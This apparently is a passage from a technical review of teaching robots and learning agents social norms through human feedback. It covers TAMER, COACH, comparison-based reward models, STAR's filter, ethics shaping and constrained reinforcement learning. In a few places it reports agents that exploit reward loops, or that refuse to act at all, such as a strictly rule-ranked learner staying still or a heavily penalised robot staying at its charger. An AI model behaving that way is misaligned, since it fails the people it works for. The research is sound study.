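If the teacher scored every action equally often in both periods, the averages would rank the actions correctly. But a robot that has learned to wait seldom pushes past, so it never receives the −6. Its model then scores pushing at 0 and the detour, after one +3 and one −3, at 0 too, even though the detour is acceptable and pushing is not. The robot still prefers waiting, so nobody notices the error until the robot can't wait, perhaps because a trolley is coming up behind it.

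Knox and Stone foresaw that the teacher's standards would be a "moving target" and chose methods that give recent signals more weight. In this case, that weighting makes the problem worse. With α = 0.25 and a starting prediction of 0, the prediction for the detour is about −0.2 after the two signals, so the robot that can't wait pushes past.

### COACH: moving the policy directly

COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, begins from the idea that people's feedback already resembles an advantage. Its name refers to a common design in reinforcement learning, where one part of the program, the actor, holds the policy and another, the critic, estimates how much better or worse than usual each action turned out. The actor then becomes more likely to repeat actions that beat expectations. MacGlashan and colleagues remove the critic and put the teacher's signal, f, in its place:

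θ ← θ + α × f × ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, and ∇π is the direction of change in θ that makes action a more likely. Dividing by π(a | s) gives rare actions larger updates, which makes up for how seldom the learner tries them.

Suppose the robot pushes past 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly between waiting and taking a detour. The teacher can't see these probabilities and has to judge the robot's habits by watching. After seeing it push nearly every time, the teacher scores a detour +3, as if the robot always pushed. With α = 0.1 and a simple policy that stores one preference per action, that signal raises the probability of a detour from 5% to 8% and lowers the probability of pushing from 90% to 86%. Much later, when the robot waits 90% of the time, the teacher scores a detour −3. The probability of a detour falls from 5% to 3%, and the probability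 of waiting rises to 93%. Both signals move the robot in the right direction because the rule never combines them into a single score for the detour.

When the teacher gives no feedback, f is 0 and the policy doesn't change, so a teacher can stop praising a habit without weakening it. This also lets the teacher use a strategy familiar from animal training, rewarding a clumsy improvement at first, then punishing it once the learner can do better.

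MacGlashan and colleagues taught the TurtleBot five behaviours, such as following a ball and backing away from it, each in under two minutes. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer could give feedback of +1, −1 or +4. The +1 and −1 signals applied mostly to the last half second of behaviour, while +4 reinforced nearly everything the robot had done in the session. The trainer could therefore use the ball to lure the robot to a cylinder and then reward the whole journey. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but neither of the two that had to be built from simpler parts.

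However, the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how COACH would respond. The same reservation applies to Deep COACH, a neural-network version tested in the video game Minecraft (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*). Two of the researchers taught it to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room. It learned from raw images, with fewer than 100 signals and 10 to 15 minutes of training per task. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but it stopped often while patrolling, and in some runs it forgot what it had learned and never recovered. Deep COACH also had lapses but almost always corrected them.

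Part of the learner's responsiveness came from a term in the update rule that keeps the action probabilities close together, so a few signals can change which action is most likely. This helps a teacher who wants to see results, but it also means the learner is only slightly more likely to follow a learned norm than to violate it.

COACH has two further drawbacks for teaching norms. Under strict advantage scoring, a robot that always pushes past receives 0 for doing so, because that is no worse than usual. The teacher would have to scold it anyway or wait for it to try something else. COACH also keeps no record of what is permissible. After the −3 in the example, the robot has a 3% chance of taking the detour and a 4% chance of pushing past, so this robot too makes the wrong choice when it can't wait. Repeated trials of pushing past, scored −6 each, would make it less likely than the detour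 again, but each trial inconveniences a colleague.

### What the convergence proofs cover

The word "convergent" in COACH's name refers to a mathematical guarantee. If the teacher's signals equal the advantage, repeated updates lead the policy to a local optimum, where no small change would improve it. People do not supply exact advantages, and a designer rarely knows beforehand what they will supply. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) therefore examined three kinds of feedback in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*. These included the advantage and the immediate reward of each action, such as 1 if the teacher wanted that action and 0 otherwise.

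They found that the original COACH can settle on the wrong policy if the feedback is immediate reward, because it ignores the discount factor. Suppose going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 and then nothing. Going left is better only if 4 + 10γ exceeds 10, which means a discount factor above 0.6. COACH behaves as though γ were 1 and goes left regardless. Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t of each episode by γᵗ:

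θ ← θ + α × γᵗ × f × e

The term e adds up ∇π/π for every action since the episode began, so each signal also credits the steps that led up to it. Shah and colleagues prove that E-COACH converges under all three kinds of feedback.

The proofs assume a perfectly consistent teacher, and they don't rule out the learner stopping at a local optimum or at a saddle point, a flat spot that is not an optimum. The proof for right-or-wrong feedback also has a less obvious gap. It adds up the teacher's approval over an endless future, in which every wrong action forfeits a point, so it fails if approval stops at the goal. The dog's owner gave this kind of feedback, and it kept the dog outside. To get the guarantee, a designer has to make the task continuing, as with VI-TAMER.

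In simulations on a 10 by 10 grid, E-COACH did well with all three kinds of feedback, so loops are not inevitable. TAMER did poorly with immediate rewards, as expected, because it relies on the teacher to account for long-term consequences. It also did poorly with advantages, although Shah and colleagues note that MacGlashan's group had found that it worked with them in other tests.

### Learning from comparisons

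Instead of scoring one action, the teacher can look at two behaviours and choose the better. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each behaviour has a hidden score r, and that the probability of preferring A to B depends on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the teacher's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising

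loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Each training step raises the chosen action's score and lowers the rejected one's, and the change is larger when the model had given the choice a lower probability. Suppose all three doorway actions start at 0 and the step size is 1. The teacher first prefers waiting to the detour, a choice the model had given a 50% probability, so waiting rises to 0.5 and the detour falls to −0.5. The teacher then prefers the detour to pushing past, a choice the model had given only a 38% probability. This larger correction raises the detour to 0.12 and lowers pushing past to −0.62, so after two choices the scores rank the three actions in the right order.

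Comparisons also stay consistent when the teacher's standard shifts with the robot's habits. A teacher who judges both actions against those habits subtracts the same amount from each, so the difference between them doesn't change. Waiting beats the detour by 6 − 3 = 3 while the robot habitually pushes, and by 0 − (−3) = 3 once it habitually waits. This holds only if both behaviours start from the same situation and the teacher judges them at the same time.

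For robots and games, the formula adds up the predicted rewards of all the steps in a clip. In DeepMind's account of the 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, three processes run side by side: the learner acts, a person occasionally compares two clips of one or two seconds, and the choices update the reward model that trains the learner. The person reviews only about 0.1% of the behaviour, but that can still mean several thousand pairs. Arumugam and colleagues note that the learner can also need millions of steps of practice against the reward model, whereas Deep COACH needed hundreds. A robot can't take millions of steps in a real corridor, so this method generally requires a simulator.

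Language models avoid most of these difficulties. A program can generate two answers to the same prompt in seconds, so both start from the same situation, and when the whole answer counts as one action there is no loop to exploit. Training a reward model on such comparisons was still the standard method in 2026. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls Bradley-Terry the default objective for training reward models on paired preferences. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which extends the approach to graded choices, describes a reward model followed by reinforcement learning as a main route for post-training. The best-known alternative, Direct Preference Optimization, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

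The teacher is no longer always a person. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, lists ordinary annotators, experts, other AI systems and automatic checkers as sources of the choices. Reward models also vary in form. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) distinguishes between pointwise models, which score one candidate alone; pairwise models, which can only compare candidates; and generative models, which write out a judgement and usually end with a coarse rating. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines numerical scores with written judgements. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on character-playing chat models in commercial use, trains the policy on pointwise scores but also evaluates it with a pairwise model. A policy that has only learned to score well on the pointwise model is more likely to fail this second check.

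A reward model learned from comparisons has no natural zero, because adding 5 to every score leaves the differences between scores, and therefore the predicted choices, unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure for this reason. The constant is harmless for single answers, but in a robot task that ends at the goal, a bonus on every step encourages the learner to delay, and a penalty on every step encourages it to finish by any means. The designer has to fix the zero point or make the task continue indefinitely.

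Comparisons rank actions but don't set a zero point, which is a more basic problem for norms because they need a line between what is allowed and what isn't. If one clip shows the robot shoving a colleague and the other shows it squeezing past, the teacher will probably choose squeezing past, and its score will go up even if the teacher thinks both are wrong. Declaring a tie doesn't help, since the teacher might think both clips are fine or both unacceptable.

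### Matching the rule to the teacher

| How the teacher judges | Suitable rule | What the designer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Scores each action against a fixed standard | TAMER, with a discount factor of 0 | That weaker praise later on does not lower the score of a good habit |
| Scores each action against the learner's recent behaviour | COACH | That the teacher sees enough to know the learner's habits |
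| Scores immediate results and leaves the learner to add them up | E-COACH | That the task is continuing and no loop pays better than finishing |
| Can say which behaviour is better, but not by how much | Comparisons | That both behaviours start from the same situation, and where zero lies |

If the teacher often presses the wrong button, the learner needs a method such as Advise, which treats each signal as uncertain evidence about the right action.

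Few teachers fit one row, because people seem to mix fixed and moving standards. A designer can find out which standard dominates with a short trial modelled on MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment with the bad, alright and good dogs. Before any training, the teacher scores the same detour twice, once after the robot has repeatedly pushed past and once after it has repeatedly waited politely. TAMER's assumption is reasonable if the score stays the same, but COACH or comparisons are safer if it changes from praise to blame. The trial should also include a few clear violations, because a teacher who scores the tenth shove more mildly than the first is judging by habit even where the norm has not changed.

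## Keeping feedback about the norm apart from feedback about the task

TAMER, COACH and learning from comparisons all use a single signal for both the task and the norm, so the robot can't tell which one a score refers to. A designer can instead add a separate feedback channel used only to judge whether an action is permissible. This is more work for the teacher, so it is worth doing only if a single signal doesn't work well enough.

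### How large a penalty has to be

In the doorway example, pushing past has an effectiveness of 10, waiting 6 and the detour 3. Suppose the designer adds everything up in one signal and subtracts a penalty p from any action that breaks the norm. Pushing past is then worth 10 − p, and the robot waits only if

10 − p < 6, so p > 4

A penalty of 5 works at this door, but it can fail when circumstances change. If a trolley is coming up behind and the robot can't wait, the best permissible action is the detour, which is worth 3, so the penalty has to exceed 7. If the parcel is urgent and getting through at once is worth 20, the penalty has to exceed 14 even when the robot can wait. To work in every situation, the penalty has to exceed the most the robot could gain by breaking the norm.

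In a small simulated task, a program can calculate how much weight to give the norm reward relative to the task reward. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a technique called ethical embedding, which chooses the weights so that every optimal policy for the summed reward is also ethical, while interfering with learning as little as possible. Other designers choose weights by testing different values. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* reports a grid search over possible weights for a pedestrian-and-vehicle game. The learner with norm rewards ended training with a collision probability of about 0.05, compared with 0.15 for the one trained on the task alone. But the norm-reward learner's final settings also doubled the weight on avoiding collisions and reduced the weight on making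 progress, so part of the gain may come from a more cautious task reward.

A very large penalty can instead discourage the robot from doing the task at all. Suppose each trip down a busy corridor carries a 1% chance of accidentally bumping into somebody. With a penalty of 1,000 per collision, the robot loses an average of 10 per trip, more than the 6 it earns by waiting politely at the door, so it does better to stay at its charging point.

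A filter makes the calculation unnecessary. The robot first discards every unacceptable action and then takes the most effective of the rest:

π(s) = the action a that maximises Hₑ(s, a) among those with Hₛ(s, a) = 1

The robot will now not push past, whether doing so is worth 10 or 10,000. The product Hₑ × Hₛ, used earlier for the teacher's overall value, leads to the same choice at this door but is less reliable. If the only permissible action were a long detour that scored −2, the product would score pushing past at 0, and the robot would push.

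### STAR's selector and filter

STAR, which Alkoby and colleagues built on TAMER, gives the teacher separate buttons for effectiveness and permissibility, and the learner trains a model of each from this feedback. At every step, an action selector proposes the action with the highest predicted effectiveness, and a "social filter" checks whether the permissibility model allows it. If it doesn't, the selector keeps proposing the next best action until one passes. The learner then performs that action and refines its models. At the door, for example, the selector proposes pushing past, the filter rejects it, and the robot waits. Like TAMER, STAR chooses each action without looking ahead.

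Separate models would help the earlier robots whose low score for the detour led them to push past when they couldn't wait. In STAR, a low effectiveness score can't make the detour look forbidden, as long as the teacher judges permissibility by the norm rather than the robot's habits. An office that changes its rules needs to retrain only the filter, because the robot's knowledge of routes is still correct.

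The filter has its own weakness, because the learner gets feedback only on actions it performs. The colleague's reaction will correct the filter if it wrongly allows a shove, but if it wrongly blocks the detour, the robot never takes the detour again and the teacher has no chance to point out the mistake. A designer would have to let the robot ask about blocked actions, or test them occasionally where nobody can be hurt.

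### The Multiagent Tetris experiment

To test STAR, Alkoby and colleagues needed a shared task in which one player's good move could annoy another. They adapted Tetris so that two learning agents took turns placing coloured blocks on the same board. Both scored when the team cleared a row, but each also liked or disliked certain colours side by side, with strong feelings counting double:

| New neighbouring colours | Effect on agent 1 | Effect on agent 2 | Team total |
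|---|---|---|---|
| Red and green | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Green and blue | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| Red and blue | −1 | +2 | +1 |

The researchers tried two social codes. Under the "global" code, a move is unacceptable only if it lowers the team total, so adding one red-blue pair is fine. Under the "simple" code, a move is unacceptable if it harms any other agent, so agent 2 may not add that pair, because agent 1 dislikes it. Neither code involves rows, so an excellent Tetris move can still break the norm.

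The researchers then compared four feedback designs over the same ten games, with the blocks always arriving in the same order. The agents received feedback about effectiveness alone, permissibility alone, both through separate channels, or both blended into one signal. The researchers also calculated the most rows a team could clear using only permissible moves.

With effectiveness feedback alone, the agents cleared the most rows but made many unacceptable moves. With permissibility feedback alone, they followed the norm best but cleared the fewest rows. With the blended signal, they hardly learned the norm. Their share of permissible moves stayed low, in most cases close to that of agents given no feedback about the norm, and they cleared a similar number of rows. With separate channels, the agents improved at both clearing rows and following the norm. In the last three games, the number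 of rows they cleared came very close to the permissible maximum and began to rise and fall with it.

These results support separate channels over this particular blend, though Alkoby and colleagues present them as curves without exact figures. The blended signal was positive if a move was effective or permissible, and negative if it was ineffective or unacceptable. A move that is effective but unacceptable meets both conditions, so the signal was contradictory in the cases where the norm mattered. A sum with a well-chosen penalty might have done better, but the experiment didn't include one.

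The teacher was a program that applied a policy a person had taught it. It judged whether a move broke the norm separately from how effective the move was, whereas human teachers might give a rude move a lower effectiveness score because it annoyed them. The program also applied one norm consistently and classed each move as either a violation or not, so the experiment can't show how well the filter works when colleagues disagree about the norm or when some violations are worse than others.

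### Learning the norm from records of behaviour

STAR needs a person to judge permissibility repeatedly. Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead infer the norm from records of what people do while pursuing various other goals. They assume that most human behaviour is ethical whatever the person's goal, so an action is probably wrong if hardly anyone takes it and probably expected if nearly everyone does.

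Let P_Q(a | s) be the probability that the learner takes action a in state s, and P_H(a | s) the corresponding probability estimated from the human records. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two, a measure of how different they are, which is zero when they match:

D = Σ P_Q(a | s) × log [P_Q(a | s) / P_H(a | s)]

The learner receives its task reward plus an extra reward F:

F(s, a) = −cₙ × D, if P_Q(a | s) > P_H(a | s) and P_H(a | s) < τₙ

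F(s, a) = +cₚ × D, if P_Q(a | s) < P_H(a | s) and P_H(a | s) > τₚ

F(s, a) = 0, otherwise

The first line punishes the learner for doing what people almost never do, and the second rewards it for doing what people usually do. The designer sets the low threshold τₙ, the high threshold τₚ and the strengths cₙ and cₚ.

Suppose people in the corridor wait 80% of the time, take a detour 19% of the time and push past 1% of the time, while the robot pushes past 90% of the time and waits or takes a detour 5% of the time each. D is then 3.84. With thresholds of 0.05 and 0.5 and both strengths set to 1, pushing past earns 10 − 3.84 = 6.16 and waiting earns 6 + 3.84 = 9.84, so the robot starts to wait. But D shrinks as the robot's behaviour approaches the recorded human behaviour, and when they match, pushing past again earns 10 and waiting earns 6. The strengths have to be large enough to keep the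 robot near human behaviour, so choosing them is another form of the problem of choosing a penalty.

Wu and Lin tested the method in three simulations. In one, a robot crossed a room of 100 squares to fetch milk, with 16 babies on the floor, five of them crying. Its task reward did not depend on the babies. With ethics shaping, it learned to avoid the quiet babies and comfort the crying ones. It comforted more crying babies than the simulated people did, because it could plan its whole route to reach them. In a driving simulation, the shaped learner hit far fewer injured cats than the unshaped learner, with no significant difference in collisions or task reward. In a second driving simulation, it rescued more elderly people stranded in traffic but received slightly less task reward.

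The "human" records in these tests came from programs designed to follow the ethical rules, so the tests could not check the assumption that most human behaviour is ethical. How often people do something is also only a rough guide to whether it is a norm. A robot might be punished for taking a harmless route that no person uses, such as a service lift, and might learn a bad habit shared by the whole office as if it were a duty. Wu and Lin point out that the records must also cover varied goals. If they all came from people on their way to the coffee machine, going there would look like part of the norm.

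### Learning the norm from text

Stories are another source, with the advantage of showing both good and bad behaviour. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) uses a text classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic in which Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always behaves well. The classifier gives each description of an action one score for "normative" and another for "non-normative". The researchers call it a normative prior because it learned to do this before the task began.

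They tried three ways of combining it with the task reward. One multiplied the task reward by the "normative" score, and another multiplied it by the difference between the two scores. The third, called policy shaping, left the reward unchanged and used the difference to re-rank the learner's preferred actions at each step.

The best method depended on whether the learner could behave well while doing the task or had to interrupt it. In a text game about stopping a bank robbery, the learner could beat up an informant or take a longer, more civil route to the same reward. With both multiplied rewards, it chose the civil route almost every time, while policy shaping was less consistent. In a post office game, the learner earned reward for stamping forms and lost a form's reward whenever it stopped to help a customer or colleague. The multiplied rewards produced almost no helping in this game,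 because helping earned no task reward and zero multiplied by any score is still zero. Policy shaping produced much more helping, but the learner achieved only about 40% of the highest task score, so it may have helped too often.

The classifier was also unreliable outside the world of the comic. Crowdworkers wrote three descriptions of each action. On average, the classifier rated "shoot robbers" as more normative (0.324) than non-normative (0.289), but "go north" as less normative (0.274) than non-normative (0.310). With one set of descriptions, a learner that otherwise preferred the civil route mixed civil and violent actions. Keeping the norm signal separate prevents task feedback from overwhelming it, but can't correct errors in the norm signal itself.

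### Punishments from written rules

A program can apply norms that a community has already written down. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, used a "normative supervisor" that translates the current situation and the rules into formal logic and passes them to a theorem prover. If the prover can derive that an action is forbidden, the system punishes the learner and keeps this punishment separate from the task reward. The logic can handle definitions, as well as exceptions such as allowing a safe right turn at a red light.

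Neufeld proves that with a separate norm reward, the size of the punishment doesn't affect which policies count as ethical. If the punishment for every violation rises from 1 to 1,000, every policy's total punishment grows by the same factor, so the policies stay in the same order. A learner that ranks policies by the norm first, and uses the task only to break ties, therefore behaves identically at either size. Neufeld also tested a learner that uses a weighted sum of the norm and task values. With that learner, the designer has to find a large enough weight instead of a large enough punishment.

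The test was a small game of Pac-Man with one ghost. Normally Pac-Man earns 200 points by eating a "scared" ghost, but the rules required it to be benevolent and defined eating a ghost as eating a person. Neufeld trained learners with and without punishments, then tested each with and without the supervisor acting as a filter. The ranked and weighted learners got identical results, so they share the lower rows:

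| Training | Filter during the test | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Task reward only | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Task reward and separate punishment | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Task reward and separate punishment | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The filter alone stopped Pac-Man from eating ghosts but made it play badly, because Pac-Man had learned a strategy that depended on eating them. Neufeld compares this to a car that learns a road is private only when it gets there and has to turn back, instead of planning a different route from the start. Punishment during training taught Pac-Man a strategy that took the norm into account, and the filter blocked the remaining violations. For STAR, this means the filter should be in place while the robot learns its task, as it was in the Tetris experiment,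 because adding one after training is likely to work much less well.

The learner must also be able to perceive the distinctions a norm depends on. In a larger maze with a blue ghost and an orange one, Neufeld changed the rules to permit eating the blue ghost. The learner kept avoiding both because its description of the board counted nearby ghosts without recording their colour. With colour added, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts per game and only 0.020 orange ones. A delivery robot whose sensors can't distinguish people from objects would have the same difficulty with any norm about people.

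### Switching between two policies

The norm and the task can also stay separate in the finished policy. In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) trained one Pac-Man policy on the ordinary game score and another on demonstrations of play that avoided eating ghosts. They trained the second with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward the demonstrator seems to be pursuing. A third program, the orchestrator, selected which policy to use at each step.

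With a moderate weight on the norm, the orchestrator used the score-seeking policy while no ghost was scared and switched to the norm-following policy as soon as one was. This division was sensible because Pac-Man can eat only scared ghosts. An observer can also see which policy chose each move, which would help an office manager find out why a robot pushed past somebody.

But the orchestrator learned from a weighted sum of the two rewards, and its behavior had a tipping point like the one at the door. Pac-Man ate many ghosts when the norm's weight was 0.215 or less and almost none when it was above 0.22. The researchers also made the division easy to discover by giving the orchestrator only one fact about the game, the distance to the nearest scared ghost. The demonstrations were more consistent than those of real demonstrators would be. They came from a program that the researchers trained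 with a penalty of 1,000 for eating ghosts and then made to move at random 3% of the time to imitate human error.

### When a hard filter fails

Suppose the trolley is close behind the robot and the only detour leads through a meeting. The robot can push past the colleague, block the trolley or interrupt the meeting, and the filter rejects all three. The selector runs out of proposals, and STAR, which assumes this never happens, has no rule for what to do next.

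When no action is permissible, Neufeld's supervisor, in its original role as a filter, uses a "lesser evil" procedure. It scores each action by how much of the rule system it violates and recommends the least bad. How well this works depends on the scoring. Interrupting a meeting might break two rules, one about closed doors and one about noise, so a simple count of broken rules would rank it as worse than a single shove. The designer therefore needs a measure of gravity, g(s, a), which is 0 for a permissible action and larger for worse violations. The robot then picks the most effective of the actions with the lowest g. Whenever a permissible action exists, this gives the same result as the yes-or-no filter.

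Ranking the norm strictly above the task has a drawback, though, because no gain on the task can justify even the smallest risk of a violation. In the larger maze, Neufeld's strictly ranked learner stayed where it started, since staying still ensured that Pac-Man would never eat a ghost. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) discusses a method that includes the task in the ranking, as a "value of achievement" among the ethical values. This lets the designer place some norms below the task, but one value in each pair still takes strict priority over the other. For violations that are merely "frowned upon", a penalty may work better, because it allows a robot carrying urgent medicine to interrupt a meeting. The designer could then reserve the filter for violations that no delivery would justify.

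Some norms apply only after another has been broken. A robot that has just pushed past someone should at least apologise, but Neufeld's system punishes it equally whether it apologises or leaves in silence. Neufeld sees no reason to punish a driver for speeding to hospital with a dying child, since the more important duty overrides the speed limit. But if a robot caused a conflict between duties itself, for instance by setting off too late to wait at any door, punishment might teach it to leave earlier.

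### Separate rewards in recent training

Instead of fixing a penalty, a designer can choose how many violations to tolerate and let the training program adjust the penalty λ after each round:

λ ← λ + η × (average violations − tolerated violations)

The step size η controls how fast λ changes. At the door, λ would start at zero and rise while the robot kept pushing past. Once λ exceeded 4, the robot would wait. This method, known as a Lagrangian constraint, finds the threshold without the designer having to know it, but it controls only the average rate of violations. A robot that shoves five people on Monday and nobody for the rest of the working week has the same average as one that shoves one person a day.

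Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, argue that good conduct on other days doesn't undo the harm done on the bad one. They trained learners in Craftax, a survival game, with one reward for the game and another for obeying a norm such as not killing harmless animals. Their own method gives each game a violation budget. The learner keeps credit for its game score only while it stays within the budget, and it can see how many violations it has already committed. The table compares the methods at similar game scores with a budget of one kill:

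| Training method | Average game score | Games with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |
| Lagrangian constraint | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Budget for each game | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |

The weighted-sum learner also killed nearly twice as often on average, which partly explains its worst games. Comparing the budget and Lagrangian learners is fairer because they killed at about the same rate, and that comparison shows a small benefit. The benefit was larger under a norm against cutting too much wood, where the budget learner committed more than one violation in 10% of games and the Lagrangian learner in 55%. When the learners obeyed the norm against killing almost completely, every method scored about 16% lower than an unconstrained learner. An automatic detector counted every violation in these tests, but a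 human teacher would miss some.

Developers of language models face the same choice when an answer can be helpful but unsafe. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) has people give separate yes-or-no judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, and treats harmlessness as a constraint. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score between 0 and 1. A completely unsafe answer therefore gets no reward however helpful it is, much as with the product of Hₑ and Hₛ. The model can still receive a high reward on a risky request by offering a safe alternative, which encourages it to do more than refuse. However, a partly unsafe answer can make up for lower safety with greater helpfulness. An answer with a helpfulness of 0.8 and a safety of 0.5 gets 0.4, the same as a fully safe answer with a helpfulness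 of 0.4.

Li and colleagues separated the two judgements differently when training language models for their simulated communities. In one exercise, a model earned 1 for the fastest action that kept the norm and 0 for anything else, including a permissible but slow action. At the office door, the detour and the shove would both earn 0. In another exercise, the model watched an agent's move and earned 1 for judging correctly whether the move broke the norm, regardless of how fast it was. A combined version drew half of each training batch from each exercise, so the same model practised both choosing actions and judging them.

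All these methods need feedback that a person or program has already sorted into norm and task. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) considers this unrealistic, because ordinary preferences reflect an unknown mixture of aims, and it tries to learn from the mixture. In the door example, a teacher who prefers waiting to the detour is thinking of speed, and one who prefers the detour to pushing past is thinking of the norm, but the learner receives the same kind of click for both.

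## Designing the feedback interface

The feedback interface determines what the teacher can express, when, and about which piece of behaviour, as well as what the teacher sees of the learner. Its controls affect whether the learner can tell a judgement about speed from one about manners. People often use the controls for purposes the designers hadn't planned.

### What untrained teachers did with a reward slider

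In the first Sophie's Kitchen study, Thomaz and colleagues asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The teachers could not tell Sophie what to do, but they could use the mouse at any moment to send a score between −1 and +1. If they clicked on an object first, the score was supposed to apply to that object. The instructions described both kinds of score as feedback, but the learning program ignored the object clicks and applied every score to the whole situation. The researchers collected the clicks to find out what people meant by their scores.

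Fifteen of the 18 teachers rewarded the empty bowl or the empty tray while it sat on the shelf in front of the robot. The robot had done nothing useful with either object, so the teachers were telling it what to pick up next. Eight people gave fewer than half of their object scores to the object the robot had just used. The program treated all these hints as feedback on the robot's last action. At the office door, a teacher who presses "good" while looking at the spot where the robot should stop would reward it for driving at the doorway.

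On average, 69.8% of the scores were positive, and most people gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still getting most things wrong. Thomaz and colleagues suggested that people may have wanted to encourage the robot, or may have given up on scolding because it produced no visible reaction. Many also stopped clicking on objects, which they said did not seem to work. The number of scores per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected feedback to tail off, and by the third quarter many people were giving about one score for every action. In interviews, teachers said they had realised at some point that their feedback was helping.

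Thomaz and Breazeal then gave teachers a way to guide the robot's next action, and in a second user study the robot's learning improved significantly on several measures. CogSci Summaries, a website that condenses published research, describes two later versions. In one, people could direct a reward at the robot itself instead of at its surroundings, and the amounts of praise and criticism evened out. In the other, the robot could undo an unwanted action. People felt less ignored when they criticised it, and it learned faster. Both explanations for the excess of praise were therefore probably partly right. Undoing actions is less useful for teaching norms, because some actions, such as spilling coffee, can't be reversed.

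### Judging an action or naming a better one

If people try to give instructions through a reward button, the obvious remedy is to let them give instructions. The two kinds of signal differ in how much they move the learner. Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, handle both in one program, which adjusts its estimate of the reward so that the resulting policy π fits the feedback better:

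after an instruction to take action a*: increase log π(a* | s)

after a score f for action a: increase f × log π(a | s)

Suppose the delivery robot pushes past people 90% of the time, waits 5% of the time, and takes the detour 5% of the time. For simplicity, assume it stores one preference per action and uses a step size of 1. The instruction "wait" then raises the probability of waiting from 5% to 24%. A score of −1 for pushing past lowers the probability of pushing from 90% to just under 89% and raises the probabilities of the other two actions equally. A score of +1 for waiting would have the same effect as the instruction, but the robot waits only one time in twenty, so the teacher might have to watch for a long time before getting a chance to give that score.

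On the other hand, "wait" identifies the best action but not which other actions are acceptable. A robot that has only been told "wait" at this door has not learned that the detour is allowed and pushing past is not. It needs someone to judge those actions.

People seem to want both to instruct a robot and to evaluate its actions. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), Vivienne Chi and Bertram Malle, psychologists at Brown University, had people teach a simulated robot to behave properly in a healthcare setting. At each step the teacher could either instruct the robot or evaluate the action it proposed, and 89.5% of teachers used both methods. They switched according to how difficult the task was, what the robot had just done and how much it seemed to have learned. A companion poster, *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* (2023), adds that the teacher's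 growing trust in the robot also influences the choice. An interface that offers only one method, or alternates between them on a schedule, therefore prevents teachers from making a choice they make sensibly by themselves.

Trust also depends on how involved the teacher is. Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, randomly assigned people to teach or only supervise a robot that went from frequent mistakes to almost none over 15 trials. The teachers lost less trust during the bad early trials and trusted the robot more on additional tasks. They also gave themselves more of the credit for its improvement, even when it learned slowly. But the experimenters controlled the robot's behaviour, so the teachers' feeling of having taught it was a poor guide to what their teaching had achieved. For a designer, the extra trust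 might be useful if it keeps teachers from giving up after a few bad trials, but it is riskier if it leads them to stop watching too soon. The title of a 2025 sequel on Brown University's list of the group's publications, *Teaching methods shape expectations, but performance determines human trust in robot learners*, suggests that the robot's performance matters more in the end.

Hsiung and colleagues used simulated teachers to test which mixture of the two methods works best. The learner moved around a 5-by-10 grid of cells in five colours, trying to reach a goal of one colour while avoiding prohibited cells of another. At each step the teacher either named the best move or scored the learner's own move, with a fixed probability for each. The researchers ran every setting 50 times, then started the trained learner from every cell and counted how often it reached the goal and how many violations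 it committed.

More instruction tended to keep violations very low, and more evaluation tended to raise the share of starting cells from which the learner reached the goal. A mixture of 70% instruction and 30% evaluation gave the best compromise, but the proportions made only a modest difference, so 70:30 is just a reasonable starting point for a designer. The simulated teachers always knew the best move, took no more effort to name it than to score a move, and chose between the two methods at random. Hsiung and colleagues expect people, who choose for a reason, to do at least as well.

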